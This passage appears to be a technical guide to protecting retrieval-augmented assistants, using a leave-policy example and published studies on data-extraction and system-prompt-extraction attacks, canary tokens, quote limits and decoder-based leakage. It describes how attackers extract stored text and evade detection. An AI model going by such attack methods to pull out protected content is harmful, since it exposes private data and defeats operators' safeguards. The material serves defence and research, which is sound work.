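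Later steps can bypass the filter. Some systems add neighbouring chunks or larger parent chunks after the search, and these need their own permission check. A cache that reuses one person's answer for another needs one too. The assistant should also give the same reply whether a document is forbidden or doesn't exist. The main drawback is that the lists in the store must change whenever someone gains or loses access to a file.

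### Six steps between the search and the prompt

Access control can't hide the structure of a text that the user is allowed to ask about. To hide it, a program has to change the retrieved chunks or their wrappers.

Wrappers can be very revealing. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, put a line above each retrieved passage with its retrieval rank and the title of its source. Suppose the leave-policy assistant does the same, and adds the file path and the similarity score. With made-up scores, its prompt holds these four chunks:

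1. Rank 1, hr/leave_policy.pdf, score 0.84: tokens 385–896 of the policy, cut at both ends.
2. Rank 2, hr/leave_policy.pdf, score 0.81: tokens 1–512, cut at the end.
3. Rank 3, travel/abroad_guide.pdf, score 0.77: part of the travel guide, cut at both ends.
4. Rank 4, hr/leave_policy.pdf, score 0.74: tokens 769–1200, cut at the start.

The table lists six ways to remove structure from this prompt, in the order a program would normally apply them. Researchers have measured the drawbacks of reordering and summarising. The other entries follow from how the prompt is built.

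| Step | What it hides | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete file paths, internal identifiers and scores | Folder names, database numbers, exact scores | Source labels, number, order and boundaries | Developers need a separate log to trace errors |
| Replace source labels with random ones for each request | File names and index numbers | Number, order and boundaries | The model can't tell which source a question names |
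| Trim chunks to whole sentences | The exact point of each cut | The cut to within about a sentence | Up to a sentence at each end |
| Merge neighbours and remove overlap | Cuts between neighbours, repeated text, the original number of chunks | The outer edges of each merged passage | Citations point to longer passages |
| Shuffle, or sort by a rule unrelated to rank | The ranking, as far as the context order reveals it | Number, boundaries and the effect of relevance on the answer | Little average accuracy with few passages, possibly more with many |
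| Rewrite or summarise the chunks | Exact wording and exact cuts | Most of the content, and often the number and order | Lost detail and extra model calls |

After the first five steps, the prompt holds two passages:

1. Label R7QX: part of the travel guide, in whole sentences.
2. Label M2KD: tokens 1–1200 of the leave policy, once.

The only boundaries left in the policy are its beginning and end, so the text no longer shows where the splitter cut it. It is also 256 tokens shorter, because the two overlaps now each appear only once. All of the policy's content is still there, and a user could still ask for it piece by piece.

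The result is this good only because the search happened to return all three policy chunks. If it had returned policy chunks 1 and 3 but not 2, the program would have had nothing to merge, and the prompt would have contained two pieces of the policy, one ending near token 512 and the other starting near token 769.

### Removing and replacing labels

Telling the model not to mention labels is weaker protection than removing them, because a model can't disclose a file path that the program has deleted. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) tested five warnings, such as a ban on producing sensitive content, by placing one before each query. The warnings reduced leakage only slightly, and an attack on the Enron emails obtained almost as many personal details as it had without them.

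Deleting paths, identifiers and scores should have very little effect on the answers, because the model seldom needs them. The program also has to remove any sentence that states how many chunks the search found. But it can easily miss details inside the chunks, such as a file path in a page footer or "page 4 of 9" at the bottom of a converted PDF.

Source labels are harder to delete because the model needs some way to cite its sources. Random labels serve this purpose without describing the source. The program should assign them without regard to order, because labelling the passages A, B, C and D from top to bottom would reveal their order, as numbers would. It should also draw new labels for every request, because permanent ones would let an outsider recognise the same passage in many answers, which would help them map the document.

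Random labels also make the wrapper harder to imitate. With 32 possible characters, there are 32⁴, or 1,048,576, four-character labels. Someone who plants a document in advance can't know which labels a later prompt will use. If that prompt has four passages, a guessed label has about a 1 in 262,000 chance of matching one. The planted text could still mislead the model in other ways.

Replacing source names with codes such as "M2KD" and "R7QX" causes a problem when users refer to a source by name. An employee may ask about the 2026 leave policy when the store also holds the 2024 edition. If neither passage mentions its year, the model cannot tell which one comes from the 2026 edition.

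Titles can help the search even if the program later removes them from the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues tested questions that identified scientific papers by an author's surname or a few words of the title. When they added each paper's title to all its chunks before embedding them, the share of questions for which the top ten chunks included all the required evidence rose from 43.5% to 61.0%, and all five answering models gave better answers. The prompts included the titles both before and after this change, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would have answered without them.

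A developer can therefore keep titles in the search index and decide separately what to pass to the model. The title "Leave policy, 2026 edition" is enough to distinguish the two versions, and any employee may see it. The developer can leave out the folder name and chunk number because they add nothing to the answer.

### Hiding the cuts

Trimming removes the half-sentences that most clearly mark a cut, so the model can't quote them.

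After trimming, the outsider can still find roughly where the chunk ends. If the policy's sentences average 25 tokens, a passage trimmed to end at token 495 still stops within about a sentence of the original cut. An outsider who estimates the chunk size from the passage's length will be off by a few per cent, which is close enough to tell a setting of 512 from one of 800. Trimming therefore prevents odd quotations better than it hides the developer's settings.

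Merging chunks that touch or overlap in the original document hides more of its structure. The program can store each chunk's position where the model never sees it and use those positions to decide which chunks to join, so it doesn't have to search for matching text as an outsider would. After merging, the model no longer sees the same rule in two sources, so separate summaries can't reveal the overlap.

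If the chunks don't overlap, the program should merge adjacent ones before it trims partial sentences from their edges. Otherwise it would delete both halves of any sentence split between two chunks, even though the search had found the whole sentence.

Merged passages still have outer edges, and their lengths follow a pattern. With the leave policy's settings, n neighbouring chunks in the middle of a long document form a passage of

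512 + 384(n − 1) tokens.

A passage made from one chunk has 512 tokens, one made from two has 896, and one made from three has 1,280. An outsider who could measure several passages would see that their lengths differ by multiples of 384, the step between chunks. To prevent this, the program could extend or shorten each passage to the nearest section heading. The edges would then match divisions that any reader of the document can see. Longer passages take more computation to process, and the added text needs the same permission check as the rest.

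If policy chunks 1 and 3 appear one after the other with no sign of the gap, the model may apply a condition from chunk 1 to a rule in chunk 3. When Banerjee and colleagues regrouped passages by paper, they marked each gap with a line of three dots. Such a mark makes the text easier to interpret but also shows the model, and possibly the user, where a passage ends. Giving every passage its own random label is a reasonable compromise because it separates the passages without indicating whether they come from the same document.

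### What a neutral order costs

Shuffling the retrieved passages hides their ranking only if the answer would otherwise have revealed it, and the order in which an answer mentions its sources is weak evidence of that ranking. Shuffling therefore gives modest protection, which a developer has to weigh against any loss of accuracy.

Shuffling a handful of passages from an ordinary search seems to have almost no effect on the average score. When Cuconasu and colleagues compared orders for five passages chosen by a reranker, all four models scored slightly higher with the passages shuffled than with the best match first. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for the largest model to 2.5 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, and none were statistically significant.

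Position did matter in a more artificial test. Cuconasu and colleagues placed one useful passage among four that were unlikely to mislead the model, and Qwen's accuracy varied between 79.0% and 82.7% depending on where the useful passage appeared. They suggest that this effect largely disappears in ordinary searches because the top results include both useful and highly distracting passages. A favourable position increases the influence of either kind, so the gains and losses tend to cancel out.

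Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more worrying results in *Stable-RAG*. They also used five passages, but made sure one contained the answer. They kept that passage in a fixed place, rearranged the other four and recorded how often this produced a wrong answer. For Llama 3 8B, the failure rate was 50.8% with the answer in the first passage and 85.5% with it in the fourth.

These figures measure something different from the earlier result, which they seem to contradict. Four passages have 24 possible orders. The paper defines its failure rate only briefly, but it appears to count a question as a failure if any of the tested orders leads to a wrong answer. A question that the model gets wrong in 2 of 24 orders would then count as a failure, although a random shuffle would produce one of those two orders only once in 12 attempts on average. The rate may also include questions that the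 model would get wrong in every order.

*Stable-RAG* also includes a test closer to what a developer would do, comparing the original order of the retrieved text with a random one for seven modified versions of Llama 3 8B on three sets of questions. Random order lowered accuracy in all 21 comparisons, by 0.3 to 5.7 points and by about 2.1 on average. A version with ordinary fine-tuning (extra training on example questions) lost 2.3 to 5.7 points. The table doesn't include the unmodified model, which many developers would use.

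Different scoring methods may explain part of the remaining disagreement. Cuconasu and colleagues had another language model judge whether an answer had the right meaning. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the answer contained the reference answer word for word, so a correct reply in different words counted as wrong. The two groups also used different search systems. For a system with a few passages, a loss of zero to two points seems a fair estimate, though some fine-tuned models may lose more.

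Shuffling can also make answers inconsistent, which averages don't show. If the answer depends on the order of the passages, an employee who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. A developer can avoid this by sorting the passages with a secret key. The program hashes the key together with each passage's identifier and sorts by the result. The same passages then always appear in the same order, but someone who works out that order learns nothing about their rank.

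Training can also reduce sensitivity to passage order. Zhang and colleagues ran a model on many orders of the same passages and trained it to prefer the correct answer in all of them. When the answer was in the last passage, the failure rate fell from 84.4% to 73.0%. Most of the failures remain, and the developer must be able to train the model.

Order probably matters more when there are many passages from one document. Laitenberger and colleagues found a gain of about five points from document order in prompts with at least 300 chunks. Banerjee and colleagues also tested document order, but they made other changes at the same time, and any of these could have caused their results. They compared three paragraphs in ranked order with the same paragraphs grouped by paper and put in document order, with abstracts, section structure and gap marks added. On 38 questions that the papers could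 answer, four of five models did better with the second layout and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse.

The order of text within a document is unrelated to rank, so a developer can keep it and shuffle only the documents. Banerjee and colleagues tested models on long prompts made of whole news articles arranged this way. With about 241,000 characters in the prompt, GPT-5 answered 86% of 50 questions correctly and Gemini 3 Flash answered 78%. They didn't test another order, so it is unknown whether shuffling lowered accuracy, but both models could still answer most of the questions.

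Even a perfect shuffle doesn't fully hide the ranking, because relevance still affects which passage the model mentions first. An outsider who averages many answers from freshly shuffled prompts might guess which passage ranked first.

### Summarising the chunks first

A more drastic approach is to have a second model summarize the retrieved text and give the answering model only the result. This makes the original wording and chunk boundaries hard to recover. If the second model summarizes each chunk separately, however, four chunks become four summaries in the same order. A single summary of all the chunks hides their number better, but it may still partly follow their order.

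The published tests measure how much text leaks, but not how much of its structure. In their 2024 experiments, Zeng and colleagues gave the summarising model the question and each chunk, and told it to keep only the relevant parts. One version had to copy these parts exactly, while the other could edit them. Their appendix reports how many distinct pieces of stored text the system copied when attacked with random web text. For the medical store, the number fell from 117 without summarising to 64 with exact extracts and 51 with editing. For the Enron emails, it fell from 114 to 86 and 63, respectively.

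Results were mixed when the attacker sought specific information. The attacker obtained 89 medical conversations about named diseases without summaries, 42 with extracts and 41 with editing. For personal details in the Enron emails, the figures were 12, 11 and 12. Zeng and colleagues write that leakage of these details increased, but their table shows no increase.

Summarising the retrieved text lowered the ROUGE-L score of the answers to the medical questions from 0.39 to 0.13. A system without retrieval scored 0.10, so by this measure summarising removed about 90% of the benefit of retrieval. The score probably exaggerates the harm, because it compares each answer with the wording of a real doctor's reply, and a summary can keep the right advice but lose the matching phrases. The experiment also used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and newer models should write better summaries.

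Liu and colleagues tested the same idea in 2025 on graph retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model first turns the documents into a knowledge graph and describes everything in it. The search then returns parts of this graph as well as passages of text. On medical data, summarising the retrieved material reduced leakage under attacks that used unrelated text, and rewriting worked better than extracting. When the attacks asked about a specific disease, summarising didn't reduce leakage of the targeted information and sometimes exposed more of the related people, things and relationships.

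They explain that the summarising model also receives the question. If someone asks about a disease, the model discards irrelevant material and keeps the details the attacker wants, those about the disease. The summary can make those details easier for the answering model to find.

Ordinary-looking questions resemble these targeted attacks more than they resemble random text, because they name a subject. A question about unpaid leave would lead the summarising model to keep the rules on unpaid leave. The attacks in both studies also contained explicit commands, so they don't show exactly what a polite request would obtain. A developer could instead write the summaries before anyone asks a question. The question then couldn't steer them, but they might omit a detail that a later user needs.

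Rewriting can also give an attacker something new to copy. In one of Liu and colleagues' attacks on the Enron emails, a graph system repeated 3,854 excerpts word for word, but only 27 came from the original emails. The rest came from descriptions that a language model had written, and these revealed much of what the emails said.

Summarising also adds delay and expense. The leave-policy assistant would need five model calls instead of one, four to summarise the chunks and one to write the answer. The extra calls are hard to justify if the only aim is to hide boundaries, since merging hides many of them without losing any content.

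### Keeping citations when the labels are random

Users still need to check where an answer comes from, and "M2KD" tells them nothing. The application can translate the label after the model has finished, in four steps:

1. Before the model runs, the program draws the random labels and stores a private list that links each one to a source and a position in it.
2. The model writes its answer and puts the label of the supporting passage after each statement.
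3. The program looks up each label and replaces it with a name that the user may see, such as "Leave policy, 2026 edition". It removes any label that isn't on the list.
4. The program combines repeated entries and shows each source once.

If two unmerged passages from the leave policy support an answer, the user sees one entry for that policy. The entry identifies the document but doesn't reveal the number of chunks, their order or their file path. To help the user find the rule, the program can add the section or page of the supporting sentence. It should use the location of that sentence, because the whole chunk's page range would show roughly where the chunk begins and ends.

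The program has to finish this translation before the text appears on the screen. Many assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the program must hold back each label until it has looked it up. If a label still reaches the user, it is a string that has no meaning in the next request. A filter can also search finished answers for these strings, which makes the labels useful as canary tokens (markers that reveal a leak).

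Banerjee and colleagues used a similar division of labour to test citations. They numbered every line of the prompt and asked the model to return its answer and the numbers of the supporting lines in a fixed format. A program then checked those lines against the correct ones. In an early version, about 44% of the citations in one layout pointed to titles or abstracts, which didn't count as evidence, so the researchers changed the instructions to forbid citing them. With random labels, the program can enforce such a rule by labelling only the passages that the model may cite.

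Translation guarantees that a label leads to the right document, but the model may still choose the wrong label or fail to cite everything it used. In Banerjee and colleagues' test, each question about news articles required two to four facts from different places. With all the necessary articles in the prompt, GPT-5 answered 86% of questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and cited every required line for only 28%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% correctly and did both for 8%. The prompts were long and had many numbered lines, so choosing among a few labelled passages should be easier.

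Asking for citations can also change how accurate the answers are. In the same test, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by 14 points and GPT-5's by 4, but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by 2. In a larger test of 200 questions, GPT-OSS-120B lost 21 points and a smaller Nemotron model lost 27. Much of this loss comes from citing sources at all, so the accuracy of an assistant that already cites them probably already reflects it. A developer who adds labels to a system without citations should measure the effect on the model they plan to use.

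## Limiting quotation and checking answers before they are sent

Merged passages and random labels change the text that the model reads, but the model can still copy that text, so a developer can also restrict the answer. A quote limit sets how much retrieved text an answer may repeat word for word, for example 15 words from each source. The developer can put this limit in the model's instructions, have a program enforce it before the user sees the answer, or do both.

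### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction is easy to add, and a model that follows it can write a fluent answer within the limit. But nothing enforces the instruction if the model ignores it. In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) told two small models not to reveal their system prompts. The instruction worked in only 18% of cases against open attacks, and in none against ordinary questions such as "How can you help me?"

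Models may respond better when an instruction describes the answer they should write. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026; not the group that attacked custom GPTs) told models to summarise the retrieved text and include only what the question required. They scored how closely the answers followed the wording of the retrieved text, with 100 for a complete copy. On a Vietnamese medical store, the instruction reduced the score from 100 to 4 for one attack and from 99 to 13 for another. On a Chinese one, the scores fell only from 61 to 36 and from 53 to 21.

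An instruction can therefore greatly reduce copying, but it can't guarantee a limit. A company that has promised a publisher to copy no more than 15 words per answer needs a program to enforce that limit. No published study seems to have tested such a program against attacks on retrieved text. The closest example protects system prompts by blocking any answer that shares a run of words with the prompt. Jiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around it by having the model rephrase the prompt.

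### Counting the copied words

To enforce a quote limit, a program needs the finished answer, the retrieved chunks and each chunk's position in its source document. It could work in five steps:

1. Convert the answer and the chunks to lower case, remove the punctuation and split them into words.
2. Find the longest runs of words that the answer shares with each chunk, and ignore runs of fewer than four words.
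3. Use the stored positions to work out where each run lies in the source document.
4. Add up the copied words for each document, counting each position once.
5. If the total for any document exceeds the limit, rewrite the copied parts and check the answer again, or block it.

In symbols, let U_s be the set of word positions in source s that the answer copies. With a limit of L words, the answer passes if

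|U_s| ≤ L for every source s.

Suppose the leave policy contains the sentence "Staff may carry over five days of unused leave until the end of March, with their manager's written approval." The assistant answers, "Staff may carry over five days of unused leave, but they need their manager's written approval. For a long absence, they must apply six weeks in advance." The program finds three runs of words that the answer shares with the policy.

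| Run of words in the answer | Length | Where the program finds it |
|---|---|---|
| staff may carry over five days of unused leave | 9 | Policy chunks 1 and 2 |
| their manager's written approval | 4 | Policy chunks 1 and 2 |
| they must apply six weeks in advance | 7 | Policy chunks 2 and 3 |

The answer copies 20 words of the policy, which exceeds a limit of 15. Both rules lie in parts of the policy that two chunks share, so adding the chunks' totals would count the copied words twice and give 40. Giving each chunk its own limit would cause the opposite error, because three chunks could then release 45 words of the same document.

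The program can now have a model reword one of the sentences, for example as "Requests for a long absence need six weeks' notice." That leaves 13 copied words, and the answer passes. Rewording a policy is risky because replacing "must" with "should" changes the rule. The program will also flag official names and standard legal phrases, so the developer needs a list of exceptions.

The check detects only exact copies. If the model writes "Staff may carry across five days of leftover leave", the longest run of words that sentence shares with the policy is three words, so the program counts nothing. A limit based on ROUGE-L, which allows gaps, would catch this sentence, but it would also catch many good answers, because a correct statement of a rule normally shares words with the rule.

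Comparing the meaning of an answer with that of the retrieved text doesn't solve the problem either. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this test may not distinguish a legitimate answer from a leak, since both are close in meaning to the retrieved text. The paper also warns that attackers can have the model disguise copied text so that word matching misses it.

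### Counting across answers and accounts

A limit of 15 words per source in each answer does little to stop someone who keeps asking. They can obtain a 300-word chunk in 20 answers, or in 27 if each quotation must repeat the last four words of the previous one so that they can join the pieces. By Microsoft's estimate of words per token, the whole leave policy is about 880 words and would take at least 59 answers. The 1,000 queries that Yao and colleagues allow their attacker would be enough for 15,000 words.

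The program therefore has to keep a running count. For each user and each source, it stores the positions of the words it has already released, R_s, and lets a new answer through only if

|R_s ∪ U_s| ≤ B,

where B is the total number of words the user may have. Storing positions means that a user who asks for the same sentence twice pays for it only once. With B set at 10% of the leave policy, or 88 words, a user could get about six quotations of 15 words.

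The count has to continue across conversations, or a user could reset the limit by starting a new one. It should also cover several accounts where possible, because ten accounts with 88 words each could together obtain all 880 words. A company that sells access to a reference work can count all of a customer's accounts together, but if it counted all its customers together, the first few readers of a popular page would use up the quotations for everyone else. Free accounts are the hardest to control because one person can open many of them.

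### What a quote limit hides

Limiting the length of quotations hides chunk boundaries better than it hides the number or order of the chunks. With a limit of 15 words, many quotations are fragments, so one that stops mid-sentence is much weaker evidence of a boundary than a long quotation that does the same. An outsider could still notice that several quotations stop at the same word, but the program has a record of where each chunk ends, so it can reword any quotation that reaches that point.

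The limit also makes it hard to join chunks by their overlap. Policy chunks 1 and 2 overlap by about 94 words, so a user limited to 88 quoted words in total could never collect the whole overlap. However, summaries of both chunks can still include a paraphrase of the same rule from the overlap.

An answer can still reveal the number and order of the chunks without copying any text. If the assistant summarises each of its four chunks in its own words, in the order they appear in the context, the program counts no copied words and lets the answer through.

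A developer can add a rule against describing the retrieved passages one by one. For example, an instruction could tell the model to arrange answers by subject and never to number or count its passages. A program can also search the answer for phrases such as "Document 4" or "the third passage". It can compare each paragraph of the answer with each passage, and rewrite the answer if every paragraph matches a different passage in the order they appear in the context.

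This last check would produce many false alarms. An answer with four paragraphs, each on a different chunk, would follow the context order by chance once in 24 answers. Matches would be more common if the developer kept chunks in document order, because a sensible explanation of a policy often follows the order of the policy.

The rule also hinders users who need to compare sources. An employee who asks how the 2026 leave policy differs from the 2024 edition needs a separate description of each, with a citation. The developer can allow this by applying the rule to retrieved passages and not to documents. The assistant may then describe each edition under its title, but it shouldn't present two passages from the same edition as two sources. Users can still see how many documents the answer cites, which they need to know in order to check it.

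### Hidden strings that reveal copying

Random source labels can act as canary tokens, and so can random strings that a program inserts into the text itself. Xie and colleagues call their version CanaryRAG, after the stack canaries that programmers use to detect attacks on a computer's memory. A stack canary is a value placed next to important data, and if it changes, something has written where it shouldn't have.

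CanaryRAG checks each question in four steps:

1. A program inserts random strings into the retrieved chunks, by default at the start of sentences.
2. The main model answers the user's question. The program holds back each short stretch of the answer until it has checked it together with the next one, in case a string runs across both. If it finds a string, it stops the answer.
3. At the same time, a second model receives one of the chunks and the user's message, with an added instruction to copy the text. The random strings should appear in this second output, which the user never sees.
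4. The program also raises an alarm if too many strings are missing from the second output.

The second model is meant to catch attackers who know about the strings and try to keep them out of the answer. A message that keeps the strings out of the answer will usually keep them out of the second model's output too, and their absence there triggers the alarm.

Xie and colleagues built three assistants with 500 chunks each and tested two attacks, RAG-Thief and the one from *Pirates of the RAG*, allowing up to 1,500 attempts with each. They counted a chunk as recovered if the output was close to it in both wording and meaning. The table shows their results averaged over the three assistants.

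| Defence | Chunks recovered by the *Pirates* attack | Chunks recovered by RAG-Thief | Computation, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 62.1% | 1.00 |
| Reranking and filtering the results | 80.3% | 61.0% | 1.06 |
| Summarising the chunks | 62.0% | 35.1% | 4.80 |
| RAGFort | 48.8% | 37.6% | 3.25 |
| CanaryRAG | 2.5% | 3.8% | 1.90 |

RAGFort, an earlier defence, reorganises the search index to keep topics apart and restricts the wording of the answer while the model writes it. The figures for CanaryRAG are for an attacker who can continue after every alarm, so a system that suspended the attacker's account would leak less text.

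CanaryRAG detected 99.2% of ordinary extraction attempts, and 94.1% and 95.6% of two kinds of attempt designed to evade it. Without the second model, detection of those two kinds dropped to 51.8% and 23.4%. CanaryRAG raised false alarms on at most 0.15% of normal questions and had almost no effect on answer quality or how long users waited.

Xie and colleagues propose blocking a user only after several alarms. If each normal question has a probability p of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least t alarms in n questions is

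P = Σ_{i=t}^{n} C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^{n−i},

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. With p = 0.15% and a block after three alarms in 100 questions, the system would wrongly block about one user in 2,000. If normal questions caused false alarms ten times as often, it would block 19% of users, and raising the threshold to five alarms would still leave 1.8%. The alarms may not be independent either, because a person who works with one awkward document could set them off repeatedly.

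A summary in the model's own words contains no random strings, so CanaryRAG should let it through. Xie and colleagues exclude this kind of leakage from their goal, since they aim to prevent large-scale reconstruction of the store rather than protect individual facts. They consider small, targeted questions too inefficient for copying a whole store.

They also claim that nobody can reliably recover fine structure, ordering or technical detail from a summary, but they offer no measurements to support this. The claim is too strong for ordering, because a summary with citation numbers can reveal the order of chunks in the prompt.

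### Replacing an answer instead of refusing

Refusing to answer when a check finds a leak can itself disclose information. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with an assistant whose hidden instructions limited emails to 100 words. They asked it to repeat sentences that contained guesses at the limit. A version that blocked leaks returned nothing when the guess was close to 100 and repeated the sentence when it wasn't, so the refusals revealed the limit.

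A quote limit has the same weakness, because refusing to repeat a sentence that an outsider has typed confirms that the sentence is in the retrieved text. When the program checks an answer for quotations, it should therefore ignore words the user has just typed, and rewrite other quotations without saying so.

PromptKeeper, the defence that Jiang and colleagues designed for system prompts, replaces a leaking answer with a new one. It first measures how probable the answer is when the model has the prompt. For an answer r with n tokens, a prompt p and a question q, this is

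M(r) = (1/n) Σ_{l=1}^{n} log Pr[r_l | p, q, r_1, …, r_{l−1}].

Beforehand, the developer collects typical values of M for answers that the model wrote with the prompt and for answers it wrote without it. PromptKeeper compares how well the new value fits each group by computing

Λ = g_with(M) / g_without(M),

where each g is the density of the values in that group. A high ratio suggests that the answer depends on the prompt. Jiang and colleagues set the cut-off so that an answer from the first group would pass only 5% of the time. If an answer fails, the model writes another with a dummy prompt, which has the same length and language as the real one but contains only general instructions.

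The test used 79 real system prompts. The scores below measure how many words the attacker's version shared with the real prompt, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column shows the score when the model has no system prompt. Even then, an attacker gets some words right by chance, so this is the lowest score a defence could be expected to reach.

| Model and type of question | No defence | Secrecy instruction | PromptKeeper | No system prompt |
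|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, open attack | 56.3 | 55.6 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary questions | 33.6 | 31.5 | 24.5 | 22.0 |
| Mistral 7B, open attack | 59.2 | 56.6 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary questions | 37.2 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 21.5 |

PromptKeeper removed about 99% of the avoidable leakage under open attacks. When the attacker asked only ordinary questions and used a program to reconstruct the prompt from the model's replies, PromptKeeper removed about 78% for Llama and 60% for Mistral.

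The method doesn't transfer easily to retrieved text. A system prompt stays the same, but retrieved chunks change with every question, so the developer would have to collect new typical values each time. Jiang and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the need for token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. More basically, an answer about leave should depend on the leave policy, and replacing that answer with one written without the policy would make the assistant useless.

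A developer could adapt the test to check only whether an answer depends on the layout. The program would calculate M for the answer with the chunks in their real order, then again with them in several shuffled orders. If the answer is much more probable with the real order, the model could write a new one from a prompt with the chunks shuffled. This would hide the order without removing any content, but it would need several extra model runs per answer, and nobody seems to have tested it.

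### How the defences compare

Most defences look best against the attacks they were designed to stop. Qi and colleagues tested four common defences against six attacks under the same conditions, using medical conversations, Enron emails, Harry Potter, and Pokémon entries. Five of the attacks include a command to copy the text, while the sixth, IKEA, uses only natural-sounding questions.

| Defence | What it does | Effect on attacks with commands | Effect on IKEA |
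|---|---|---|---|
| Query Block | A model rejects messages that seem to seek extraction | Stops most of them | None |
| Threshold | The search drops chunks that are not similar enough to the question | Strong when the search text is unnatural, weaker when it resembles the stored text | Small |
| System Block | An instruction forbids the model to reveal raw or private text | Reduces leakage in most tests | Small |
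| Summary | An instruction asks for a summary with only the necessary details | Reduces copying | Reduces an already low level of copying |

Qi and colleagues conclude that no single defence gives complete protection. At the search stage, a strict similarity threshold comes closest. Requiring a similarity of 0.5 or more cut retrieval to almost zero for nearly all the attacks, but the search then also missed many documents that users needed.

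The benchmark measures leaked text and meaning, so it can't show which defence best hides the layout of a prompt. The Summary instruction could even make the layout easier to see if the model summarises its passages in turn. But the instruction also restricts the model to necessary details, which should make the layout harder to see, because the model should then omit the travel guide when someone asks about leave.

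In an additional test on Harry Potter and Pokémon, a defence called SAGE reduced the similarity in meaning between answers and retrieved text more than Summary or System Block did. It rewrites the whole store before anyone asks a question, so the original wording never reaches the prompt. Rewriting the 1,300 Pokémon entries would cost $1.60, but Qi and colleagues estimate that the 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. Like other rewriting, SAGE could hide where the original text was cut, but not the number or order of the passages.

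Overlap between chunks gave the defender a small advantage. Qi and colleagues compared whole records with fixed-length chunks that overlapped by 20%, and the attacks obtained less private information per retrieved token from the chunks, partly because the overlap made the search return some text twice. Overlap can thus slow down an attacker who collects facts, even though it helps one who wants to reassemble the exact document.

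### Leakage without any quotation

Checks on wording also miss information that affects an answer without appearing in it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, using secret numbers and facts about users, but they didn't test the number, order or boundaries of retrieved chunks.

In the main experiment, the researchers put a random number in a model's prompt and told the model to keep it secret. All eight models refused every direct request for the number. The researchers then sent harmless requests and trained a second model, the decoder, to guess the secret from the answers. The decoder learned from answers that the target model had written with other secrets, which the researchers had chosen.

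The decoder recovered all four digits in 82% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6 when the researchers used each recovered digit to choose the next request, and in 44% when the requests were fixed. Random guessing would succeed in 0.01% of cases. The success rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was also 44%, but GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast revealed nothing about four-digit secrets.

Most of these requests were harmless but unlike the questions that people ask about documents. Requests for lists of random numbers leaked the most, while open-ended writing tasks leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets. In a separate test with real user prompts and a one-digit secret, the researchers deleted every digit from the answers. A decoder still identified the secret from the remaining text 61% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 10% by chance. Normal answers can therefore carry some information about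 a secret, though a one-digit secret has only ten possible values.

Fairoze and colleagues think the main cause is that a model avoids the number it must protect. In a long list of random two-digit numbers, each value should make up about 1% of the entries. If 42 almost never appears, it may be the secret. They measure this avoidance as

suppression = 1 − P(secret)/P_uniform,

where P(secret) is how often the model writes the secret among numbers of that length, and P_uniform is how often it would do so by chance. A value of 1 means that the secret never appears. Models with more suppression generally leaked more, mainly because of a large gap between the leaky models and the resistant ones. When the prompt held several other numbers of the same length, the decoder could recover only the protected one.

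This may explain why stronger secrecy instructions sometimes made leaks worse. The table shows how often the decoder correctly guessed each digit of a two-digit secret under four of the five instructions tested. Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

| Model | Long, formal policy | Standard instruction | One short sentence | Note in a file about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
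| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30% | 23% | 24% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

The decoder was trained only on answers written under the standard instruction, so it may have done worse with the short sentence and the note partly because those answers were unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity can't explain why the long policy raised its accuracy on four models. The figures come from a single run with ten secrets per test, so small differences mean little.

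The experiment on user memories is closer to retrieval. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection from 15 facts about one person, asked it to do routine tasks such as writing an email, and trained a decoder to tell which facts had been in the prompt. They compared the decoder with a language model that looked for facts mentioned in the text. At a false alarm rate of 2.4% for both, the decoder detected 14.0% of the facts that were present and the language model detected 8.2%. From one email, the decoder correctly inferred that the prompt mentioned two books about adoption, although the email was unrelated to them.

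Someone might use a similar decoder to tell whether a particular chunk was in the prompt. They would need example answers from prompts with known chunks, which an outsider can't produce without a copy of the leave policy. The developer still has a reason not to write an instruction such as "Never reveal that there are four passages." That instruction puts the number in the prompt and marks it as a secret, and the model doesn't need the number to answer a question about leave.
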